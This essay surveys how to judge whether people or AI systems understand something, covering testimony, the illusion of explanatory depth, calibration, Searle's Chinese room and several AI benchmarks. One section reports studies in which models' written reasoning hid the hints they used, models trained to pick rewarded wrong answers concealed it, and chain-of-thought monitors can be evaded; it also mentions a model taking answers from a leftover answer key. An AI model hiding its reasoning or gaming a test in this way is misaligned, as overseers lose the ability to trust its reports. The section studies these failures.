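Suppose *p* is that a house caught fire and *q* is that a connection in its breaker box had worked loose. Electricity heats whatever resists it, at a rate equal to the square of the current times the resistance. A tight connection has almost no resistance, but a loose one might have half an ohm. At 20 amps, it would give off 20² × 0.5 = 200 watts, as much heat as two 100-watt incandescent bulbs, in a space about the size of a fingernail. The breaker doesn't trip, because it responds to too much current, and a loose connection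 doesn't increase the current.

An electrician can do everything on Hills's list. She can follow the fire investigator's report (1) and tell the owner in plain words why the box got hot (2). If she had found the loose connection a week earlier, she would have warned of a fire (3). If she hears that a heater's plug fits badly in its socket, she expects the plug to scorch (4). She can also infer the loose connection from the burnt box (5) and a bad fit from a scorched plug (6).

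Pritchard describes a young boy who asks his father why their house is on fire. His father, who has asked the firefighter in charge, tells him the cause was faulty wiring. The boy may have no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He can still do (5), because he has just heard the answer, and by changing a few words he may manage something that looks like (2). He could also reverse the sentence to infer (3), that faulty wiring leads to fires. But he won't know what to expect of the heater, or why its plug is scorched. So the judge will learn the most from (4) and (6), if she chooses similar cases the agent hasn't heard about.

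### Whether a speaker can pass understanding on

Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, sets out three ways other philosophers say understanding differs from knowledge: it comes in degrees, it is immune to some kinds of luck, and it has a different relationship to testimony. Sliwa denies that they are different states. In a 2013 talk, *Knowing and understanding*, she argued that understanding is a way of knowing. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* reports Sliwa's later view that a person understands why *p* if and only if she knows enough about why *p*. On this view, the boy knows a little about why his house burned down and the electrician knows much more, and how much is enough depends on the situation. The same goes for Khalifa's minimal understanding. Since one person can tell another what she knows, she can also pass on understanding.

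Everyday examples support Sliwa. If a colleague phones to say she will miss the meeting because her train was cancelled, we understand why she isn't there, and we learned it entirely from her. Kenneth Boyd, who also thinks speakers can pass on understanding, calls this kind of understanding "easy".

But harder examples support Hills. Grimm imagines that none of the gauges in his Volkswagen work, and that a mechanic tells him the ignition switch is bad. He would have an excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but he might still not see how a bad switch could stop the gauges from working. Similarly, he says, a student can accept a teacher's word for every step of a mathematical proof, and for every further explanation of a step, and still not see why the theorem is true.

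Grimm still thinks that understanding is knowledge. He compares it with knowing something *a priori*, by thinking it through rather than by observation or on someone's word. A child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 only because her teacher said so knows it, but not a priori. To know it a priori, she has to see for herself that it must be true. So nobody can pass on a priori knowledge just by stating it, and understanding could be a similar kind of knowledge. To show that testimony can transmit understanding, Sliwa therefore needs more than the claim that understanding is knowledge.

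A defender of Sliwa could question whether the boy really knows that his house burned down *because of* faulty wiring, a reply Grimm considers in a footnote. Perhaps a person can't sincerely accept "*A* because of *B*", rather than just say the words, unless she can say something about what would happen to *A* if *B* were different. Sullivan similarly argues in *Understanding: not know-how* that understanding involves the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge that something is so. If that is right, knowing why may take as much ability as understanding why. But then it is also doubtful that the boy learned why his house burned down just by being told.

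How much understanding a speaker can pass on depends on what the listener can already do. If the firefighter tells an electrician over the phone that a connection had come loose, the electrician understands at once, while the boy could hear the same sentence and understand almost nothing. The colleague with the cancelled train is easy to understand because nearly every adult already knows how trains and meetings work.

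Sliwa would have a judge ask where the agent's account came from and how much of it the agent knows, while Hills would have her look for abilities that no source can pass on. A sensible judge will do both. A reliable source gives her a reason to think the account is true, but she still has to test whether the student can use it and understands what the teacher understood. Tests of ability alone don't show that the account is true. A reader who has mastered a consistent but false history of the Comanche can explain it in his own words and answer questions about what would have happened if the Comanche had lived differently. Unless the judge knows the true history, she can't tell his answers from those of someone who read an accurate book.

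### Good informants and good explainers

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, approaches the question of whose word she should take by asking why people have the concept of understanding at all. He builds on Edward Craig, who argued that people speak of "knowing" to recommend good sources of information to one another. Hannon proposes that people speak of "understanding why" to identify good explainers, whom everyone needs because nobody can work everything out alone.

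Someone looking for Yankee Stadium needs a passer-by who knows where it is, even if he can't explain why it is there. But someone who wants to know why her house burned down needs a person who can explain it. Hannon thinks most everyday questions are like the one about the stadium. A judge who only needs a fact would therefore waste time by demanding understanding.

Being a good explainer takes more than reciting a good explanation. Hannon imagines a presidential candidate who memorises a paragraph on climate change for his speeches without knowing what greenhouse gases are. Following Khalifa, Hannon adds that a good explainer can usually tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. If we trust the candidate's source, we could take his word that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but we shouldn't ask him whether planting trees would make up for a new power station.

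This requirement also gives a reason to side with Grimm about unreliable books. A reader who believes a made-up history that happens to be true would have believed a false one just as readily, so she can't tell good explanations from bad, and we shouldn't send others to her for explanations. Hannon doesn't draw this conclusion, but he says that if luck threatens the purpose of the concept of understanding, we have a reason to regard it as incompatible with luck.

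Someone might object to Hannon that people are good explainers because they understand, not the other way round. He replies that we can say what a good explainer does without first saying what understanding is. He also has to allow for people who understand but can't explain, such as someone who has learned from Lipton's orrery why Mars seems to move backwards. Hannon says such a person understands only if she can explain it to herself.

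This answer protects the theory but makes it less useful for judging whether someone understands, because we can't hear what people explain to themselves. It also shows that explaining things to others is only one reason to want someone who understands. A homeowner with bad wiring wants an electrician who will find the loose connection before it starts a fire. She may reasonably hire one who explains badly, provided there is other evidence that he can tell a dangerous connection from a safe one.

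## Discounting confidence and fluent explanation

A homeowner choosing an electrician often has little to go on except how sure he sounds and how well he explains the fault. Both seem to be evidence that he understands it, since an electrician who has found the loose connection will usually feel confident and be able to describe it. But people can feel just as sure, and explain just as smoothly, when they are wrong.

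### The feeling of having understood

*Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) argues that the "sense of understanding", the satisfaction people feel when an explanation suddenly makes sense, leads scientists and laypeople alike to accept the explanation, and often to stop looking for a better one. False explanations can produce this feeling too. The philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote of turning a good explanation back and forth like a key in a lock, and Trout remarks that the alchemists surely felt the key turn. The ancient physician Galen presumably felt the same satisfaction when he attributed a patient's melancholy to black bile.

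Trout traces the feeling of understanding to overconfidence and hindsight bias. Overconfidence makes people surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants, and hindsight bias makes an outcome seem predictable once people know it. Someone who hears that a spray can had burst beside a heater may feel that it was bound to, but she might have found it equally natural to hear that the can survived. Trout says the feeling could be evidence of a good explanation only if the two were at least positively correlated, and he denies that they are.

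He does mention sound explanations that felt right. In 1913, the physicist Jean Perrin wrote of his wonder that very different experiments gave such similar values for the same molecular quantity. But Perrin's evidence was the agreement between the values, which other physicists could check without sharing his wonder.

De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, replied to Trout by defending a conception of understanding that depends on its users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. Trout says the same about the feeling and good explanation, so they disagree mainly about whether anything else that depends on the user matters to science. De Regt thinks the ability to use a theory does. Trout's argument doesn't count against this, because a skill can be real even if people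 misjudge whether they have it, as many bad drivers do. As *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out, both philosophers identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

The feeling of understanding is still useful. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes it as a signal that we know enough to stop searching and try something. A mechanic, for example, has to attempt a repair before she understands the car completely, or she would never finish.

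Ylikoski also objects that Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations and relied on research into overconfidence in general, which other psychologists have criticised for its methods. Trout's case would be stronger if people misjudged their understanding in particular, and there is experimental evidence that they do.

### Ratings before and after explaining

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments on what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the version in which participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, with each step causing the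 next.

After each explanation, the participants rated again how well they had understood the thing at the start. They repeated this rating after trying to answer a question that experts considered central to how it works, and again after reading an expert's explanation. Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped sharply in several of the studies and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

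Other researchers later calculated from two of the studies that the effect was 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating afterwards was lower than about 69 per cent of the original ones. The drop is substantial, but people who claim to understand zippers may still know something about them.

Rozenblit and Keil compared these ratings with ratings for other kinds of knowledge. People judged fairly accurately how well they knew facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. The recycling worker who says he knows how to vent a can is therefore probably right, but his claim to know why cans burst is less reliable.

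Keil suggested four reasons for the illusion. People may confuse what they remember with what they could work out by looking at the object. Anyone holding a can opener can see how its wheel grips the rim, and may think she knew this already. People may also mistake one level of explanation for another, so someone who knows that brakes slow a car feels she knows how the brake lines and pads do it. Testing oneself is hard because a person who hasn't yet explained something doesn't know what a complete explanation would contain. And people seldom explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

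Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A participant who rates her understanding of speakers highly may likewise mean that she knows how to use one, when the experimenter is asking about the mechanism. A judge can avoid this confusion by asking, "What happens inside the speaker when you press the button?"

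### Who has the illusion, and what the fall measures

Psychologists have since found the illusion in many groups and across many topics. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders showed the illusion for devices but not for procedures. Other psychologists have found it when people rate how well they understand what a proposed government policy would do.

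Education helps only in part. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Matthew Fisher and Keil found that more educated people accurately judged how well they could explain familiar everyday topics but overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. A physics graduate might be realistic about how wireless internet works and too confident about the laws of thermodynamics. One possible reason is that people rate themselves partly by what they think they ought to know, but the evidence is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overrated their understanding more when they thought a topic was more desirable to understand, but in their 2024 experiment, with 255 students and events from national history, desirability had no direct effect.

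After people try to explain one thing, they also lower their ratings of how well they understand other things, so gaps they find in that explanation may not fully account for the drop. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for those they hadn't. In another, people who had tried to explain a zipper said they knew less about how snow forms. Ratings sometimes fall just because people give them a second time, so the later experiments included a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything.

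Failing to explain a zipper can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow, so at least part of the fall in ratings must be a general loss of confidence. But another part seems to depend on how well people explain. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, ratings fell further when people had explained an item worse than they had expected to. The thesis also reports that people overrated their knowledge of familiar film plots, contrary to the original result, and that the illusion disappeared when the list included common procedures. A second rating is therefore probably more accurate than the first, but it still depends on what else the person has just been asked about.

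Scientists may have an illusion of understanding about their own research. Ylikoski argues that they use the same mental equipment as everyone else and have no expert answer to compare their explanations with. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Scientists also rely on colleagues in other fields, and they can't use their own sense of understanding to judge how well those colleagues understand something. Ylikoski presents these claims as hypotheses, and Keil's experiments didn't test them.

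In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends preregistration and formal models as remedies. Both work against the biases Trout describes. With preregistration, a scientist writes down her prediction, so she can't later persuade herself that she expected the opposite. With a formal model, she has to fill in every step of her explanation to put it into equations. Someone judging an electrician can use the first remedy by asking him what he expects to find before he opens the breaker box.

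### Explanations that come from an AI system

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*. They argued that scientists who treat AI tools as collaborators with superhuman abilities risk three illusions. They may think they understand something deeply because a tool can explain or predict it. They may think they are considering every hypothesis worth testing, when they are considering only those the tools can test. And they may think a tool's output reflects no point of view, although it reflects one that comes from the tool's data and makers.

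*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes how people may think they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source. The article predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as AI systems make answers easier to get. Experiments with search engines lend this some support. People who had used Google to answer ten trivia questions rated their own memory and thinking higher than people who answered without it did.

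To show that AI explanations cause the same problem, researchers have to measure both what people learned and what they think they learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured both in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one. They then did 17 per cent worse in an exam without the chatbot, but didn't think they had learned less. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. They did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI, but thought they had done better.

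Students in both groups overestimated how much they had learned. The experiment shows that a student's satisfaction with a tutor, human or artificial, is a poor substitute for an exam. It doesn't show that AI explanations are bad for understanding, since many students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked for answers.

Readers also misjudge whether an AI system's answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

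Technical language has a similar effect. "The can burst because of a thermal overpressure rupture" means little more than that the can got hot and burst, but people rate circular explanations like this more highly when they contain jargon. They become more critical if they have to answer follow-up questions or give their own explanation.

### What a model reports about itself

A fluent explanation is even weaker evidence about the model that produced it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Developers train language models to produce text that people find convincing, which he argues favours lovely explanations.

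He tested models on two tasks, choosing settings for a compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) and choosing settings for training a neural network. In the task where measurements revealed little about the causes of success, the models' actions scored 31 percentage points higher than their explanations. In the other, where the causes were easier to observe, the explanations scored 30 points higher. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from the text which kind of failure to expect.

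The combined difference of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91. The two jobs also differ in ways other than how much a model can observe, and Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that observability causes the reversal. But the separation alone is enough to worry anyone judging a model. Others have found models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

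Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this reasoning accurately records how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In such cases, the written reasoning mentioned the hint on average 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

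The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that matched a hint. The models learned to do this nearly every time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one.

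The hints were easy to use, however, and a model could follow one without writing anything down. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that if a task is hard enough that a model can't solve it without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text, where a reader can find them. Similarly, people can add 6 and 7 in their heads but usually need paper for long multiplication. Even so, a model's explanation of how it adds can be wrong.

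A model can also state how confident it is. A speaker is *well calibrated* if, for example, 80 per cent of the claims she makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the probabilities the model assigned to exam answers with how often those answers were correct. The two matched closely after the initial training on text, but much less closely after the further training that made the model more helpful in conversation. The report tested the model's internal probabilities, and the confidence a model states in words may match its accuracy less well.

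On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions published in January 2025, GPT-4o answered fewer than 5 per cent of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence was typically more than 80 percentage points too high. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the exam includes only questions that leading models, including GPT-4o, had failed to answer. Even so, a user could not have told from the model's stated confidence that these questions were beyond its ability.

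Good calibration wouldn't be enough either. A model that states 60 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Weighing a self-report

How much a claim of confidence is worth depends on how often people who don't understand would make it too. Suppose half the electricians in a town understand a certain fault. Of those who do, 90 per cent say they are sure, and of those who don't, 80 per cent say so. Hearing that an electrician is sure raises the probability that he understands from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent, because

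0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53.

If only 30 per cent of electricians who don't understand the fault said they were sure, hearing this one say so would raise the probability that he understands it to 75 per cent. The homeowner can't tell from listening to him how often electricians in her town say they are sure without understanding the fault. She needs to know how often he has been right about similar faults when he was sure.

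An admission of doubt is more informative than a claim of confidence. In the first town, an electrician who says he isn't sure has only a one-in-three chance of understanding the fault. His admission is good evidence only while he has nothing to gain from seeming modest, and electricians will soon stop admitting doubt to a homeowner who punishes them for it every time.

If she asks him to rate his own understanding, she should wait until he has tried to explain the fault, and give the explanation more weight than the rating. His training is a reason to expect a better explanation, but he still has to give one. For an AI system, she would need a record of its stated confidence and its accuracy on similar questions, and she should start a new record when the developer changes the model.

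A model's written reasoning is better evidence that it used a shortcut than that it didn't. If the model writes that it took the answer from an answer key left in its files, a judge has good grounds to throw out the score. If it doesn't mention the key, she still can't assume that it didn't use it, and she should remove the key and ask again.

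## Testing understanding with questions and tasks

A judge who can't rely on an agent's reports about itself has to test the agent with questions or tasks. Some philosophers think passing such a test could never be enough, because an agent might give all the right answers and still understand nothing.

### Whether good answers could ever be enough

John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in 1980. He imagined that he, knowing no Chinese, was sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He finds the matching shapes in the rule book, copies out the characters listed there and pushes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but Searle understands none of it. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than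 he does in the room, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that if he memorised the rule book and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics don't accept this, because what he can report in English may not show what the memorised program understands. The dispute is hard to resolve because both sides agree about what the room can do.

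Luciano Floridi denies that large language models understand anything. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), his reason is that they neither reason nor work like the brains of people or animals.

Barman, de Regt and their co-authors defend a *behavioural conception* of understanding, on which it is an ability to perform certain tasks and we should judge it by performance. They reply to Floridi that it is unclear why understanding should require one particular kind of mechanism. Examiners mark a student's answers without looking inside her head. We test knowledge in the same way, since nobody can observe a belief directly. They conclude that we shouldn't dismiss a model just because it "guesses the next word".

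This is a good reply to Floridi. A quartz watch keeps time without anything like a pendulum, and a model might likewise understand without working like a brain. It doesn't answer Searle, whose example includes a man who follows every rule and can tell us that he understands nothing. But Searle grants that the answers from his room are as good as a native speaker's, so a judge who wanted to know whether a can was safe to burn could ask the room without deciding whether anything in it understands.

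The judge needs to know whether the agent will keep answering well. A test covers only a few of the countless cases that an ability covers, so an agent could pass by having memorised those few. This problem is greater with a new model than with a student, because teachers have long experience of how students who pass an exam do afterwards, and nobody has such experience of a new model. The judge therefore has to choose questions that an agent without the ability would probably get wrong.

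### Three kinds of question about a pendulum

Barman and colleagues measure how well an agent understands a phenomenon by whether it has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence, and can correctly infer how the phenomenon would differ under a broad range of other conditions. They test these with what-questions, why-questions and counterfactual questions. Their framework answers two of Lawler's objections to de Regt's criterion, because it applies to a particular agent and allows for degrees of understanding.

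One example is a pendulum made of a small weight on a light string one metre long. A typical what-question is "What is its period?", meaning the time the weight takes to swing across and back. The formula given earlier, 2π√(*L*/*g*), gives 2.01 seconds when *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. The framework allows an agent to look this up, so a right answer doesn't by itself show that the agent understands the pendulum.

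Why-questions come in three kinds. Some are about a single fact, such as why a longer pendulum swings more slowly. Others are about a contrast, such as why a clock with a steel pendulum loses time in summer but not in winter. (Steel lengthens slightly as it warms, and 20 degrees of warming makes the clock lose about 10 seconds a day.) The third kind is about a similarity, such as why a brass weight and a wooden one swing at the same rate on strings of equal length. An examiner who varies the contrast makes it harder for an agent to pass with a memorised paragraph.

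An agent that only quotes the pendulum formula can calculate that a longer pendulum is slower but hasn't explained why. To explain it, suppose we release a one-metre pendulum and a four-metre pendulum from the same angle. At any given angle, gravity speeds up both weights along their paths at the same rate, but the long pendulum's path is four times as long. Its swing therefore takes twice the time, just as a stone takes twice as long to fall 20 metres as to fall 5.

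Counterfactual questions can be about what would have happened or what an intervention would do. Here are four changes to the one-metre pendulum, each with the correct period and the period the simple formula gives.

| Change | Correct period | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| String four times as long | 4.01 s | 4.01 s |
| Weight twice as heavy | 2.01 s | 2.01 s |
| Moved to the Moon | 4.94 s | 4.94 s |
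| Released from 60 degrees | 2.15 s | 2.01 s |

Doubling a pendulum's mass does not change its period, for the same reason that heavy stones fall no faster than light ones. On the Moon, gravity is about a sixth as strong, so the period is about √6, or 2.5, times as long.

The formula fails for the wide swing because it assumes a small one. The force pulling the weight back is really proportional to the sine of the angle, which grows more slowly than the angle itself. At 60 degrees, it is 17 per cent weaker than the formula assumes, so the weight takes longer to return. To correct for this, we multiply the simple period by

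1 + *θ*²/16 + 11*θ*⁴/3072 + …,

where *θ* is the release angle in radians. For 60 degrees, *θ* is 1.047 and the first three terms add up to 1.073, so the true period is about 7 per cent longer. For 10 degrees, the correction is only 0.2 per cent. If a clockmaker relied on the simple formula and let the pendulum swing out to 60 degrees, the clock would lose more than an hour and a half a day.

A student who knows only the formula will get the first three rows right, so only the last row shows whether she knows when to stop using it. Barman and colleagues also recommend asking about changes from outside the model, such as what happens to a weight on a spring if the spring breaks. For the pendulum, we could ask what happens if somebody cuts the string. An agent that only puts numbers into the formula would still answer 2.01 seconds.

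An agent's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly and how much each question counts, so the choice of weights can change who scores higher. Suppose a test has ten what-questions, five why-questions and five counterfactual questions. Maria gets 10, 4 and 1 of them right, and Paul gets 5, 4 and 5. If every question counts the same, Maria wins 15 to 14. If why-questions count double and counterfactual questions count four times, Paul wins 33 to 22. Reporting the three scores separately is safer.

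According to Barman and colleagues, a person who can answer counterfactual questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but not the other way round, so a test with only the hardest questions would give no credit for partial understanding. This is a good reason for a teacher to ask all three kinds. But the order of difficulty isn't strict, since the person who learned from Lipton's orrery could answer counterfactual questions about Mars without being able to say why it seems to move backwards. Someone deciding whether to let an agent change things should care most about the counterfactual questions, because a wrong answer to one of them leads directly to a wrong action.

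### Judging a teacher by the student

Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022 to test an AI system by having it teach. A human student talks to a teacher, either a person or an AI system, who tries to explain a scientific theory and its qualitative consequences. A human referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in various contexts, Krenn and colleagues say the teacher understands the theory. They built the test on de Regt and Dieks's criterion of intelligibility and added the idea that an AI system has gained understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert.

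Barman and colleagues make three criticisms of the test. The teacher may understand the theory but have a student who learns badly. The teacher and student may both be wrong in the same way. Then the referee can't tell them apart and has to pass the teacher. The test also doesn't specify which contexts count or how different two explanations must be, so the result may depend on who the referee is.

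The bad student is the least serious of these problems. Krenn and colleagues say only what follows if the referee can't tell the explanations apart, so a bad student makes the test inconclusive but doesn't make the teacher fail. Shared error is worse because it lets mistaken teachers pass. A confident teacher who believes that heavier pendulums swing faster could easily produce a student who explains this just as well.

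Barman and colleagues would replace the referee with exams for both the student and the teacher. The student takes one exam before the lessons and another afterwards, with different questions on the same material. The improvement in the student's score measures how well the teacher passes on understanding. Only the teacher's own exam can provide evidence that the teacher understands, because a good textbook would also raise the student's score.

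These exams require somebody who knows the right answers, but an AI system may have discovered something that nobody else knows. Barman and colleagues suggest that scientists write down counterfactual questions nobody can answer yet, record the system's answers, and mark them once experiments have shown what the right answers are.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands rhyme schemes by asking for a definition and perhaps an example, rather than asking about every possible poem. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued in 2025 that so few questions are enough because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A few well-chosen questions will therefore identify nearly everyone who has it wrong. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do.

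In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) retell an example in which researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on rhyme. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a poem to complete whose first line ended with "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

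Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann think the name is too harsh, because the model did have relevant abilities. It could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake, but it used neither ability when it wrote the line. One poem by a model from 2024 can't show how often this happens in current models, but it does show that a model can have these abilities and fail to use them when it writes. A pupil with the same abilities would be unlikely to have written that line.

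If a few questions can't rule out strange misunderstandings, the judge has to ask more. An agent that gets three in ten questions wrong has a 17 per cent chance of answering five in a row correctly, because 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, but less than a one in a thousand chance of answering twenty correctly. This calculation assumes that the judge picks her questions at random from everything the agent will have to deal with. Twenty questions about short pendulums with small swings would leave wide swings untested.

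### Counterfactual questions without a single answer

The pendulum questions have exact answers, but many questions people ask an AI system don't. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on both kinds. IfQA contains factual questions with an altered premise, and CounterBench contains formal problems that specify the variables and their connections. For their own test, WhatIfBench, they collected 220 open questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Each model wrote free-form answers to these questions.

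Good answers to these questions can differ, so the researchers marked the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into claims and checked whether the answer explicitly supported each causal link between them. It also marked each answer against requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks.

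| Model | WhatIfBench (out of 100) | IfQA (% correct) | CounterBench (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 91.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 90.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |

Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and last on CounterBench, so a good score on one kind of counterfactual question is a poor guide to performance on another. The most common fault in weak WhatIfBench answers (those that scored below 60) was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect. It appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 per cent of DeepSeek's. For example, an answer might claim that friendships would be stronger without smartphones but not explain why. Weak answers also strayed from the premise, in 15 per cent of cases for GPT-5.5 and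 30 to 39 per cent for the other models.

The marking seems fairly reliable. The scores correlated at 0.83 with human markers' scores, which correlated at 0.94 with one another, and the ranking stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4. A reply that only restated the question scored 6. Answers of different lengths scored almost the same, so the models weren't earning marks just by writing more.

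But a score of 65 can't be read like a school exam mark, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and they report no scores for people who answered the same questions. Wang and colleagues also point out that their measure of causal links covers how well an answer supports its claims, not whether the claims are true. A false but well-connected history of the telephone could score well on it. WhatIfBench is therefore better for finding gaps in a written argument than for deciding whether a model understands the subject. Most of the companies whose models the researchers tested have since released newer ones, which may do better.

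### Predicting experiments

*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, avoids the problem of truth by using experiments that scientists have carried out. Its 405 questions are about results in physics, chemistry and biology that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. Models trained before then couldn't have read the results, and the researchers turned off web search. One question asks which of several antifreeze chemicals, applied for three minutes to the larvae of a marine worm, leaves the most larvae alive after freezing and thawing, and the correct answer is that they all do equally well.

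Scale AI's *SciPredict* tested fifteen models, which predicted between 14 and 26 per cent of the results correctly. Human experts answering questions in their own fields got about 20 per cent. On the *SciPredict* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 25 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23 and GPT-5.2 scored 21. The small Llama 3.1 8B came last with 15 per cent, not much better than guessing. Two-fifths of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options, so random guessing on those alone would score about 10 to 13 per cent on the whole test. All the models on the leaderboard date from 2025 or earlier.

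The experts and the models may understand science even if they fail to predict an experiment's result. Many experiments are worth doing because nobody can work out the result beforehand. A biologist may understand freezing and cell damage very well and still be unable to say which chemical will save the most larvae.

The experts did much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. Their predictions were right about 80 per cent of the time when they judged that a result could be predicted without the experiment, and about 5 per cent when they judged that it couldn't. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time either way, and their confidence in their answers was no better a guide to which were right. A laboratory could therefore save money by skipping experiments whose results an expert considers predictable, but it would gain nothing by using a model's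 judgment in the same way. This seems better evidence of a difference in understanding than the total scores, because understanding a theory includes knowing what it can't predict.

### Acting well and explaining well

WhatIfBench and SciPredict test what a model writes. Chacón Sartori also tested what the model does, in the compiler and neural-network experiments described earlier. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and repeated the tests with GPT-5.2. In each round, the model looked at some measurements, proposed a cause, chose one change to make and saw the result.

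When the model chose settings for a compiler, 72 per cent of its changes improved performance, but only 41 per cent of its explanations matched the measurements. In one case, its explanation for a change was that it would help the program find data in the processor's fast memory more often. The program ran at most 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate at which it failed to find data there stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so something else had made it faster.

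For the neural network that learned to recognise images, 90 per cent of the model's explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 per cent of its changes helped. In one round, it correctly attributed unstable training to a new training method. It then limited the size of each training step, a standard remedy, but the network's error on new images rose by 52 per cent.

The exact rates are uncertain. In an appendix, Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, and the average success rate of its compiler changes never exceeded 33 per cent. He doesn't explain why this is so much lower than 72 per cent. An explanation could also match the measurements by coincidence, or be correct about something he didn't measure. But the individual cases don't depend on these averages, and they show why a judge should test explanation and action separately.

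Chacón Sartori concludes that an agent understands only if it acts well *because* its explanation is right. This is reasonable, though if the explanation has to be in words, it would exclude a craftsman who works superbly and can't say how. Someone who must rely on the craftsman can check his work. The connection between explanation and action matters more when she wants to use an agent's explanation to predict what it will do next.

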